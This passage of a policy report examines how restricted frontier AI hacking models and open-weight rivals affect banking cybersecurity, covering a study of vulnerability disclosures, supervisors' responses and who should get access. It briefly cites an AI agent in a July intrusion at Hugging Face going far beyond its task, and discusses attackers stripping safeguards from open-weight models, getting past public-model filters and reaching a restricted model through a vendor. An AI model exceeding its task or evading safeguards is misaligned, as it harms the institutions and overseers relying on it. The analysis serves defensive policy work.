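Woodward and Rogoyski think many more countries could control how a model runs than could train one. An authority could run another developer's model on its own computers, with its own staff and security rules. But Anthropic does not let customers download Mythos, so for now an authority that wants this control has to use an open-weight model.

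### Open-weight models as a fallback

Open-weight models are the most direct answer to sovereign access risk, because nobody can withdraw a model that a central bank has already downloaded. They have also become much better at hacking. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. On three of AISI's new simulated networks, which have stronger defences than the earlier ones, it performed about as well as Mythos 5. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

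An authority shut out of Mythos 5 in June would therefore have waited about five months for a comparable model it could download. ENISA negotiated access to Mythos 5 itself in three months, only about two months less, and a downloaded model comes without a foreign government's conditions. However, the models were compared on attacks against simulated networks, and one that matches Mythos 5 on those could still be worse at finding flaws in a bank's own code.

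Attackers get Kimi at the same time as defenders and can remove its safeguards. This makes a fallback more urgent for a central bank that relies only on a restricted American model, because criminals could still use Kimi if the bank lost access to that model.

Running such a model requires a cluster of AI chips. The earlier Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter, its weights would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than fits in a single chip's memory. A large central bank could afford a cluster, but a small country's supervisor might have to share one with other agencies. Renting the computers from an American cloud company would bring back some of the dependence on Washington.

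The best open-weight models now come mainly from China. Woodward and Rogoyski consider using them a more capable and more politically exposed option than people commonly assume. A government could ban Chinese models from its financial system, or the developers could stop publishing their weights. Existing copies would remain, but a ban could make them illegal to use, and without new releases they would gradually fall behind the attackers' tools. Security officials might also fear a hidden weakness in the model. Running it on an isolated network would reduce the risk of it leaking information, but it could still miss flaws.

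A central bank should use the best restricted model it can get and keep an open-weight model ready as a backup. It should test the backup on the same code beforehand to learn which flaws the backup misses and how long staff would need to switch.

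## Whether early access made software safer

Governments and banks wanted Mythos because they expected it to help them fix flaws before attackers could use them. Thomas Mosk's *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Queen Mary University of London, November 2026), the most detailed test of that expectation, found that firms with early access published far more flaws than before and fixed reported ones just as quickly. The evidence that attackers did less harm is much weaker, and almost none of it concerns banks' own software.

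### How Mosk measured the effect

A flaw that becomes public usually gets an entry, called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), in an international list. The entry names the affected product and often the person who found the flaw. Mosk collected all 176,384 CVEs from January 2024 to October 2026 and added 720 flaws that appear only in China's national database, all in Chinese products. Mosk used two catalogues of known attacks, kept by CISA and the security firm VulnCheck, to identify which flaws attackers had used.

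The study counts thirteen organisations as having access: the twelve launch partners of Project Glasswing, and IBM, which joined in May. They might have published more flaws in 2026 even without Mythos, so Mosk compared them with 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Anthropic's terms bar companies controlled from China, so none of these firms could have joined.

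The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a Glasswing firm goes from 30 published flaws a month to 90, while a Chinese firm goes from 4 to 6. The first figure tripled and the second rose by half, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling (3 ÷ 1.5). Mosk did this for all the firms at once, from October 2025 to September 2026, with the equation

log(1 + *N*) = *firm* + *month* + *β* × *access* + *error*,

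where *N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The *firm* term absorbs lasting differences, such as Microsoft's size, and the *month* term absorbs anything that affects all firms equally. *Access* is 1 from the month a firm received the model and 0 before that, so *β* measures the extra growth at firms with access.

The estimate is right only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without Mythos. Nobody can check this directly, but the groups did not diverge significantly in the months before the partners got the model. When Mosk reran the analysis as if the launch had happened a year earlier, the effect disappeared. Adding nine Russian firms, which Anthropic also bars, changed almost nothing because they had only ten published flaws in the period.

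### More flaws found, and no slower repairs

The estimate of *β* was 0.784, which means access multiplied disclosures by about 2.2. For a firm that had published 29 flaws a month, that is about 36 more. High-impact flaws, which Mosk defines as those that could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%. Flaws that an attacker could use remotely without an account roughly doubled.

AI models are especially good at finding memory errors, because a crash immediately confirms the error. But the number of flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, also roughly doubled.

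After gaining access, the average Glasswing firm published 32 flaws a month that its own team had found, up from about 4. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just clearing out old reports.

Mosk checked whether engineers could keep up by using records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes flaws found by researchers to software makers. Glasswing firms did not become slower at fixing these flaws relative to other makers, and the data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that package Linux for users also passed on fixes as quickly as before, with a median delay of one day.

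Outside researchers, who earn bounties for reporting flaws, did not have Mythos and now had to compete with firms that did. Mosk followed 7,237 of these researchers. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had never worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese firms' code. They were as likely as before to stay active. Some of the benefit may therefore have reached software whose makers did not have the model.

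The shift is small in absolute terms. For researchers who had done most of their work on Glasswing code, it amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years, and part of it may be the continuation of a decline that began in 2025. Newcomers more than made up for the drop, so outside reports to the Glasswing firms roughly tripled.

### Why the exploited share fell

Publishing a flaw also shows attackers where to look, so more disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. However, Mosk found no detectable change in the number of exploited flaws when comparing the Glasswing firms with 26 large non-Chinese firms.

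An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a group of firms publishes 1,000 flaws in six months, and attackers exploit 14 of them within a month of publication. The firms then get the model and publish 2,200 flaws in the next six months.

| | Flaws published | Flaws exploited | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% |
| After, if attackers ignore the extra flaws | 2,200 | 14 | 0.6% |
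| After, if attackers use some of the extra flaws | 2,200 | 20 | 0.9% |
| After, if the firms fix some flaws before attackers find them | 2,200 | 9 | 0.4% |

The share falls in all three cases, even when attackers exploit 20 flaws instead of 14. If they ignore all the extra flaws, it falls by almost 0.8 points, close to the fall in the real data. Mosk calls this dilution and treats the fall in the share as suggestive.

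The result is still useful because it shows that the number of published flaws doubled without a matching rise in attacks, although the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds. But it does not show that customers were safer, because fixes for 1,200 other flaws do not help a bank if an attacker breaks in through one of the 14.

Customers become safer only if attackers would otherwise have found some of the extra flaws. That is plausible, but any benefit would take time to show up. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used that summer. The Glasswing firms together also have only about four exploited zero-days a month, so even a large fall would be hard to see in six months.

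The count of exploited flaws is also imprecise. After the launch, it includes only flaws published in April and May, because Anthropic admitted more firms in June. Mosk's margin of error for exploitation within three months runs from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of almost 40%. The comparison with Chinese firms is just as uncertain, because attackers exploited only eight of those firms' flaws within three months of publication, and because security firms and agencies tend to detect attacks on Chinese products much later.

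Mosk's data end on 28 October, before attackers could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. If attackers lacked the time to exploit the extra flaws in the summer, better tools may now let them exploit more of those flaws wherever users have not installed the fixes.

### How much of the rise came from Mythos?

Anthropic chose the Glasswing firms because so many people depend on their software. Most are large companies with big security teams, so they may have gained more from a new model than an ordinary firm would. The Chinese firms are also very different from the Glasswing firms. Five companies account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' flaws, and three of those five make routers.

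A more serious problem is that Chinese firms could not use other American models either, so the comparison captures the combined effect of Mythos and models such as GPT-5.5, which went on sale in April. Mosk tried several alternatives, and the estimated effect shrank in all of those below.

| Version of the comparison | Approximate rise in disclosures |
|---|---|
| All Chinese firms | 120% |
| Glasswing firms allowed their own long-term trend | 100% |
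| Only the 27 Chinese technology firms identified by name | 90% |
| Separate allowance for Claude Opus 4.6, on sale since February | 60% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms, up to May | 40% |

The 26 non-Chinese firms could use GPT-5.5, so that comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of Mythos. But it ends before most of the rise, which partly explains the low figure. Some of the 26 may also have been among the unnamed organisations that Anthropic admitted in April, which would make the effect look smaller. An effect between 40% and 120% seems reasonable.

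Disclosure rules are another possible source of error. China requires companies to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they and researchers can share abroad. These rules have applied since 2021, so they cannot by themselves explain a change in April 2026. Tightening them that month would have reduced Chinese disclosures and made Mythos look more effective than it was, but disclosures rose from 157 a month to 193. The authorities could still have held back flaws that never reached a public database.

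Later figures show a rise far beyond the Glasswing firms. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 major software makers and open-source projects. The monthly record before Mythos Preview was about 490. The count reached about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) covers every organisation that issues CVEs. Its count of serious flaws rose from 2,035 in January to 8,492 in October, then fell to 7,995 in November. The October count includes about 52 critical flaws a day, up from almost 20 in the spring.

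Like the spring count, these figures partly reflect how many people are looking for flaws. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* adds that hundreds of organisations issue CVEs, each with its own practices and limited staff, and that growth had already sped up in October 2022. But growth was much slower then than it has been recently. In Epoch AI's data, the number of serious flaws took more than three years after that date to grow two and a half times, then quadrupled in nine months.

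Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from publishing about 28 flaws a month to more than 700 after June. It may have joined Glasswing by then, or used other models. Either way, the increase outside the original group makes it hard to credit restricted access alone.

### The backlog of unpatched flaws

The finding that repairs did not slow down applies only to flaws that someone has fixed or published. Software makers usually publish a flaw together with its fix, so a flaw still waiting for a fix often does not appear in the data. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, according to the company's update of 22 May, but Mosk's estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month.

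The backlog is easier to see in open-source software, which Anthropic scans itself. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones from its November version (Anthropic, 2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
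| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without a known patch tripled. Maintainers fixed about three flaws a day over this period. At that pace, they would need almost four years to work through the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more.

Many more flaws may be confirmed, because outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws that Anthropic's models had flagged by November. The reviewers confirmed 94% of those they checked as real, although Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

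The backlog could be smaller than the table suggests. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, so some are probably false alarms. Severity is also uncertain. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of the flaws that both it and the maintainers had assessed as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Garrity also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while its detailed ledger showed 202.

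In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking the public to trust data it would not release. Anthropic has since published more details, but outsiders still cannot check most of the findings.

Even allowing for these doubts, repair is clearly the bottleneck for open-source software, where volunteers do much of the work. Anthropic says some of them asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies that pay engineers to fix their own code can patch flaws faster. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, using a weaker model than Mythos.

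A patch protects only the people who install it, and Mosk could not observe whether they did. Crisanto and colleagues cite Verizon figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA considers critical, down from 38% a year earlier. Unpatched software also became the most common way in for attackers, accounting for 31% of breaches. These figures mostly predate Mythos, but they suggest that many users were falling behind even before the number of patches grew.

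### Banks and central banks

Mosk's results provide almost no evidence about the software that banks write for themselves, because a bank has no reason to publish a flaw in a program that nobody else runs. JPMorganChase, one of the thirteen organisations with access, published no flaws in the period. Neither did the five large banks in the comparison group, although four of them already had Mythos in April.

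Such records can leave out many bugs. Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, had found about 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview by late May, according to Anthropic, but Mosk's data include no published flaws for Cloudflare in April or May.

The banks' own accounts suggest that Mythos gave them a lot of work, but those accounts are less alarming than Anthropic's count of serious flaws. ARY News' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* reported in May that the model was uncovering hundreds to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity. Banks were patching some of them in days instead of weeks, and a source warned that they might have to take systems offline more often. Even low-severity flaws can matter, because Mythos can chain several together.

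Bank of America brought in about 1,000 contractors in the second quarter to help some 3,000 of its own staff fix flaws that Mythos and other models had found, according to *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026). *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that the work cost more than $100 million. Jamie Dimon expected JPMorganChase to deal with the flaws in its own applications in "a year or so" and wanted big banks to work together on patching the open-source programs they share, according to American Banker's *Mythos is 'very high risk'*.

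Suppliers are also patching more often. In November, Wong (2026) reported in *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* that FIS, which sells software to financial firms, had moved to monthly security patches and was more than doubling its spending on cybersecurity. That should shorten the wait for fixes, but it also means more frequent updates.

All of this is evidence of effort and expense, but not yet of fewer successful attacks. No bank has published how many serious flaws it found, how many it fixed, or how many break-ins it avoided. The closest thing to a measured benefit comes from Anthropic, which says Mythos Preview helped a partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but that involved detecting fraud rather than fixing software.

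The results for software makers apply best to the products that banks and central banks buy, since anyone who installs the updates benefits. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a report that recommends focusing on the flaws that matter rather than expanding security programmes in line with the CVE count. That is sensible advice for a central bank facing four times as many serious flaws as in January.

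The results apply less well to the code that a central bank writes for its own payment system. Mythos would probably find flaws there too, since it found many kinds of flaws in very different products. But outsiders usually cannot read that code, so attackers may be less likely to find the same flaws. Fixing them first may therefore prevent fewer attacks, though each attack prevented could matter far more. Repairs would also be harder, because staff would have to test every change without interrupting payments. Few central banks could assign 4,000 people to the work, as Bank of America did, so many would probably have too few engineers to fix all the flaws.

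## What supervisors asked of banks, with or without the model

Supervisors without Mythos still had their ordinary powers over banks, and many used them within weeks of the Glasswing launch. They wrote few new rules. In a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, Crisanto and colleagues reviewed how authorities in eleven jurisdictions responded. Most of these authorities told banks to do what existing rules on cyber risk already require, but faster.

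| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April | South African Reserve Bank | Sets out expectations on continuous monitoring and the role of boards |
| 30 April | APRA (Australia) | Warns the industry that AI models will make attacks faster and more likely |
| 12 May | BaFin (Germany) | Announces a new division for short "IT spotlight" inspections |
| 15 May | Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Bank of England and Treasury (Britain) | Issue a joint statement on AI models and cyber resilience |
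| 22 May | Financial Services Agency and Bank of Japan | Formally request short-term measures from financial institutions |
| 2 June | Hong Kong Monetary Authority | Sends banks a circular and sets up a task force |
| 7 July | European Central Bank (ECB) | Asks the largest euro-area banks for action plans |
| 28 July | Monetary Authority of Singapore | Sets up a task force with the banks' association |
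| 31 July | The three European Supervisory Authorities | Call for consistent supervision of these risks |

These authorities agree partly because they read one another's guidance. The ECB, for example, referred banks to the UK statement and to advice from Singapore, Canada and Australia.

The supervisors' demands differ more in force than in content. The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury said in a footnote to their statement that they did not intend to introduce new expectations. By contrast, Claudia Buch's *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026), a letter from the chair of the ECB's supervisory board to bank chief executives, set a deadline of 31 October for banks to submit a plan with specific measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. The ECB supervises about 111 of the euro area's largest banks, according to National Technology News' *ECB presses banks over AI-driven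 cybersecurity risks*.

Buch also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027, and offered to consider changes to some inspections. This was a useful concession, because the staff who answer a supervisor's questions about patches may well also install them.

Pape (2026) reported in *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* that American regulators had set no formal expectations by late May. New York State's financial regulator had, however, published guidance on 21 May. The Federal Reserve preferred to leave banks some flexibility in how they adopt AI.

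### What the demands mean in practice

Canada's banking supervisor, which had emailed banks about Mythos in April, later published a bulletin on frontier AI. The supervisor expects boards and senior managers to get timely information about how faster attacks could affect their firm's ability to prevent, detect and recover from an intrusion. They need it because intruders could spread through a network within half an hour, and a security team may need permission to take a payment service offline on a weekday afternoon. A bank whose risk committee meets once a month therefore has to decide in advance who can give that permission.

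The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury want firms to assess and fix software flaws "more quickly, more frequently, and at scale", with automation where appropriate, but they did not specify a number of days. In voluntary guidance in June, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a British group of regulators and financial firms, said it expects repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. Buch recommended that euro-area banks start with internet-facing systems, then move to cloud services and critical internal systems.

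Buch also reminded banks that they remain fully accountable for the risks of work they outsource. They should find out whether their suppliers are ready for flaws and patches to arrive faster, and require rapid repairs in their contracts. But neither the ECB nor the British authorities limited how much a bank may depend on one supplier. APRA came closer to challenging that dependence with its questions about sovereign access risk, because a bank has to consider losing the supplier altogether to answer them.

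In its advice on isolating breached systems, the ECB assumes that "perimeter defences will be breached". It therefore advises banks to divide their networks into segments, so that an intruder who takes over a branch computer, for instance, cannot go straight to the payment system. Banks should also keep verifying users, devices and programs inside the network. These measures could make a real difference against AI models, since the models had to move from machine to machine in AISI's simulated attacks, and each added barrier creates another step that can fail or set off an alarm.

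Isolation can also interrupt a bank's services. The European Systemic Risk Board points out that a bank must either respond automatically and risk an interruption or give an attacker more time inside its systems. An automatic response to a false alarm could cause an outage when there was no attack.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority put particular weight on recovery. In June it told banks to review their defences on the assumption that models allow attacks at machine speed, and to improve their ability to respond and recover. It is also developing a new framework with the industry for testing that ability, since a bank that has never restored its payment records from a backup cannot be sure how long it would take. The tests might involve scenarios like those the ECB suggested: a zero-day that compromises many systems at once, an attack that destroys data, or the loss of a cloud provider.

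Singapore's task force is meant to help banks share information about using AI for security, and to write guidance on detecting and stopping AI-driven attacks. Hong Kong and Japan set up similar groups. Japan's also includes technology firms, which are often the only ones who can fix a flaw. Sharing works best for attack methods and flaws that already have patches. Details of an unpatched flaw are riskier to share with a large group, a problem that the American clearing house Gold Eagle also faces.

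### Banks' own AI agents

Crisanto and colleagues do see a need for some additions to the existing rules, mostly for AI agents that banks use themselves. The Financial Stability Board proposed practices for this in a 2026 consultation report. Boards would limit what AI may do without a person and decide which uses the bank prohibits. Each agent would have its own identity on the network and only the permissions it needs. A person would approve high-impact actions, and staff would be able to stop the agent.

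The guidance is mainly about how financial firms adopt AI, but it also advises them to patch fast enough to keep up with AI-driven attacks. A bank could patch faster by letting an AI agent install patches automatically, but it would have to give the agent powerful access to important systems. The intrusion at Hugging Face in July showed how far an agent can go beyond its task. If the agent can only propose patches, the bank is safer from its mistakes but has to wait for a person to approve them.

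### The ESRB's warning

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a formal warning on the same day as the ECB's letter. It had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The warning is addressed to the system as a whole and does not oblige banks to act, but the ESRB wants supervisors to take it into account in their work.

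The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) describes three imbalances: between attackers and defenders, between well-equipped and poorly equipped institutions, and between the EU and the countries where most leading developers are based. Its options for reducing them are fairly general:

- The EU should adopt measures that give it and its member states adequate and timely access to new models.
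- Financial authorities should consider closer cooperation across the sector, alongside the simulated attacks and cyber stress tests they already use.
- Operators of important payment and settlement systems should thoroughly review their defences, and supervisors should make sure that they do.
- Supervisors should check that boards are committed to reducing the risk and have planned and paid for a response.

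The ESRB also objects to giving access only to certain kinds of institutions or certain countries, because this would fragment the EU's single market in finance. The objection is fair as it applies to competition between banks. Taken literally, though, it would rule out giving payment systems the model first, even though the ESRB considers their protection essential.

The rest of the list relies heavily on tools that authorities already have, and the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) admits that no fully effective framework exists for attacks on many institutions at once. One gap is information about the technology that firms use. Some firms do not have to keep a register of their technology contracts, and the ESRB cautions that the registers may omit open-source components and suppliers further down the chain. If a model finds a flaw in a small piece of open-source code, supervisors may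 not know which banks use that code.

### When a quick patch causes an outage

Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, wanted banks to install patches faster because attackers can work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs. But a bank that skips its usual tests to save time may break the system it is patching. The ESRB expects some institutions to have to choose between delaying patches and skipping tests if too many critical patches arrive at once.

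An invented example shows how the balance changes. A bank receives a patch for an important system. If it installs the patch without testing, there is an 8% chance of an outage, which would cost €10 million. Each day of testing halves that chance. But each day of waiting also carries a small chance, *p*, of a break-in that would cost €40 million. After *t* days of testing, the expected cost is

€10 million × 0.08 × (½)^*t* + €40 million × *p* × *t*.

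Suppose that *p* used to be 0.04% and that AI models raise it to 0.4%.

| Days of testing | Expected cost before AI models | Expected cost with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | €800,000 | €800,000 |
| 2 | €232,000 | €520,000 |
| 5 | €105,000 | €825,000 |
| 10 | €161,000 | €1,601,000 |

The best testing time falls from five days to two. A bank that keeps its old five-day schedule now does slightly worse than one that does not test at all. Even with the best schedule, the expected cost is about five times what it was, so faster patching offsets only part of the increase in risk.

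Better recovery helps more in this example. If the bank can quickly undo a bad patch, so that an outage costs only €2 million, it should install the patch immediately, at an expected cost of €160,000. This is a good reason for supervisors to ask for recovery tests and faster patching together. Real numbers would vary a lot between systems, and a bank might sensibly test a patch to its payment system for longer than one to its office computers.

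The calculation also leaves out other banks. If hundreds of banks install the same faulty update within hours, their systems all fail at once, as many did in the CrowdStrike outage. Suppliers could release an update to a few customers first, but that gives attackers time to study it while the other customers are still unpatched. For the most dangerous flaws, a bank may have to switch off the affected feature or isolate the machine until it has tested the patch.

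Supervisors can make it easier for banks to patch promptly by changing how they treat downtime. The Institute of International Finance, which represents large financial firms, argues that banks should patch outside their normal maintenance hours when necessary. Crisanto and colleagues report that it wants authorities to see planned downtime as a sign of responsible security, not as a failure. The argument is sound, although the industry has an interest in more lenient treatment. A bank that expects criticism for taking its app offline for an hour on a weekday has a reason to leave a flaw unpatched until the weekend. Supervisors would still need to stop banks from passing off ordinary failures as planned work.

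### Small banks and slow suppliers

A small bank often cannot choose how fast to patch. If it rents its main banking system from a supplier, it has to wait for the supplier to write, test and install the fix. FIS, one such supplier, now provides monthly patches, but if a fix misses one release, the flaw could still stay open for weeks unless FIS issues an emergency fix.

Some security costs are also fixed. A bank with 200 employees needs security software and specialists just as a bank with 200,000 does, but has much less revenue to pay for them. The European Systemic Risk Board suggests extending existing industry initiatives to the use of frontier models, so that institutions could respond together. For example, several small banks with the same supplier could pay for one search of its software for vulnerabilities and share the results, though they might need the supplier's permission.

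The ECB's advice to require faster repairs in contracts will probably work better for large banks. A supplier can ignore a small customer that threatens to leave, particularly if moving to another system would take years. Pressure on suppliers therefore has to come partly from the authorities. At a meeting of euro-area finance ministers on 9 November, Buch warned that AI could make banks even more dependent on outside suppliers, according to *Banche* (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor). On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for authorities to find "quick and dirty" answers and to act on poor patching by big technology companies.

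The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require software makers to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but it does not fully apply until December 2027. Much of the period in which the ESRB expects attackers to have the advantage may come before then.

### How much of this requires Mythos?

In May the ECB asked banks to use the AI tools they already had to look harder for flaws, including minor ones. Few euro-area banks could have used Mythos at that point, so the ECB may have been working with what was available. It was still good advice, since attackers can combine minor flaws. In July Buch described the threat as a long-term change that did not depend on any single tool. She let banks decide where AI would help them search for flaws, provided they assessed the risks first and kept people in charge.

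Nearly nine in ten of the large euro-area banks that the ECB supervises directly already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). That figure covers all uses, so it may include banks that use a chatbot to summarise documents but have never used one to search their code.

Little of what supervisors asked for requires a restricted model. Without Mythos, a bank can rewrite a supplier's contract, divide its network, practise restoring its data, install patches that its suppliers have already released, and decide who can shut down a system. It needs engineers, money and the willingness to interrupt its business for this work.

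Many banks are behind on this ordinary work. Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reported on 20 November that the ECB's annual review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three-quarters poor scores. A deficiency can be small, so the second figure is more worrying. In the July letter, Buch told banks to fix without delay the weaknesses that supervisors had found in earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. The ECB knew about those weaknesses before Mythos existed. A bank that still has not fixed them probably has more urgent needs than a longer list of flaws.

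The FCA similarly concluded in September that the discovery of flaws was speeding up faster than British firms' ability to respond. A better model would widen that gap unless it also sped up repairs.

A restricted model is more useful to an institution that, like the Fed, runs software nobody else can inspect, if it has already done the basic work. The model can also help its security team rehearse an attack at realistic speed. Swift, which carries payment messages between banks worldwide, and the New York Stock Exchange have reportedly received Mythos. Both are better candidates than an average bank because so many other firms depend on them.

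The lack of a comparable model also handicaps the supervisor. The ECB can tell from an action plan whether a bank has hired engineers and set dates for its repairs, but it cannot easily tell whether the bank's tools miss flaws that an attacker's model would find. On 7 December Buch said that the ECB was reviewing the plans and would share its findings with the industry, according to Data Governance Signal's *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*. The ECB could learn more by asking a few banks to search the same software for flaws with different models and comparing the results.

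The phrase "existing AI tools" also covers much more than it did in May, because banks can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro. Attackers can download it too, so banks that put off the ordinary repairs while waiting for Mythos now have less time to finish them.

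## Who should have access, and on what terms

Most banks can make their overdue security fixes without Mythos. Payment operators and the makers of widely used software have more to gain from it, and someone has to decide which of them may use it. In June Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. Project Glasswing then had at most a thousandth of that number, so the dispute is mostly about how quickly to widen access.

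### The case for narrow access

The argument for keeping the group of users small has four premises:

1. An unfiltered restricted model lets attackers do things they cannot do with the tools they already have.
2. Every added user brings more accounts, employees and suppliers through which an attacker could reach the model.
3. A small group of software makers can fix the worst flaws for everybody.
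4. A leak would do more damage than the added users' repairs would prevent.

If all four are true, the developer should admit only those software makers until they have fixed the worst flaws.

In April 2026 attackers probably had nothing as good as Mythos Preview. By December they could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5, so only the newest restricted models would still give them an advantage. The filters on public models matter at least as much as the limits on who can use Mythos. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5, which is sold to the public, scored 67.6% on a test of long attacks with its safeguards off, while the restricted Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. An attacker who got past the filter on Opus would have little need to steal a Mythos account.

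Software makers can fix shared programs for everyone, and Glasswing's early results suggest that they found far more flaws without slowing their repairs. But they cannot fix a bank's own code. "Until the worst flaws are fixed" is also not a usable stopping point, because in early November only about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to 680 open-source projects had a known patch, and each stronger model will find more.

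Anthropic made wider release conditional on stronger safeguards. On 22 May it said that no developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to the public. It repeated this on 2 June, and a week later it released Fable 5. It may have finished the safeguards that week, but excluded organisations cannot tell when they will get access if the developer both sets the condition and judges whether it has met it.

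### The case for wider access

The argument for letting more organisations in soon also has four premises:

1. Criminals and hostile states will have similar models within months, whatever the developer decides.
2. Excluded organisations have serious flaws that nobody with access will look for.
3. They need a head start, because repairs take longer than attacks.
4. Their repairs would prevent more damage than the added risk of a leak would cause.

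In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the chair of the House of Commons Treasury Committee that, based on the expert evidence, it was only a matter of time before such capabilities spread. He also called some restriction an important part of managing the risk. These views are compatible because a delay of a few months still helps if defenders can use the time.

Some of the pressure for wider access came from inside Glasswing. Jim Zemlin, head of the Linux Foundation, said the best tools must not go only to the organisations with the most money and staff, according to American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos*. He was thinking of open-source maintainers, who look after code that banks depend on but have never had the budgets of large security teams.

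Rob Thomas, a senior vice president at IBM, which was not a member of Glasswing at the time, argued that "security improves more often through scrutiny than through concealment". That is a good reason to let many people inspect a program's code, but a weaker one to let them use an unfiltered hacking model, because inspecting a model's output does not make the model safer.

The case for wider access is weakest in assuming that new users will fix the flaws they find. An organisation that finds 500 flaws and fixes 20 is left with a list of 480 ways to break into its systems, and it must keep that list secure.

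### What would decide between them

An invented example shows which facts matter. A developer is deciding whether to give one more bank access to its restricted model. Each month it has the model, the bank would fix flaws that would otherwise have cost an expected €1 million later. There is also a 0.1% chance each month that an attacker gains access to the model through the bank. If that happens, attacks using the model would cause €200 million of damage a month until the point when attackers would have had a similar model anyway.

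If the developer's lead over attackers is *L* months, the benefit of admitting the bank is €1 million × *L*. The chance of a leak during the lead is 0.001 × *L*, and on average a leak comes halfway through, so the expected cost is

0.001 × *L* × (*L* ÷ 2) × €200 million = €0.1 million × *L*².

| Situation | Benefit | Expected cost of a leak | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month lead | €12 million | €14.4 million | Keep the bank out |
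| 6-month lead | €6 million | €3.6 million | Admit it |
| 12-month lead, but the developer stops any leak within a month | €12 million | €2.3 million | Admit it |
| 6-month lead, but the bank repairs only 30% as much | €1.8 million | €3.6 million | Keep it out |

A short lead over open-weight models favours admission because a leak then gives attackers less of an advantage. In this example, the break-even lead is ten months. Open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind, which supports wider access unless a leak would be much more harmful than the example assumes.

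Who should have access, and on what terms, also depends on how quickly the developer detects misuse and how well the bank can make repairs. Supervisors could measure how fast banks make repairs, but the chance of a leak and the damage it would do are much harder to estimate. A developer that knew them precisely would have reason to keep them secret.

### The leak in April

The leak premise has had one public test. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since launch day. Its source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic told SiliconANGLE (2026) that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to Fortune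 (2026), the group got in partly because one member was a third-party contractor.

The incident shows that unauthorized users can get into a restricted model almost immediately. It is weaker evidence that the number of approved users was the problem. The group came in through one of Anthropic's vendors, not through a Glasswing partner, so admitting fewer banks would not have stopped it.

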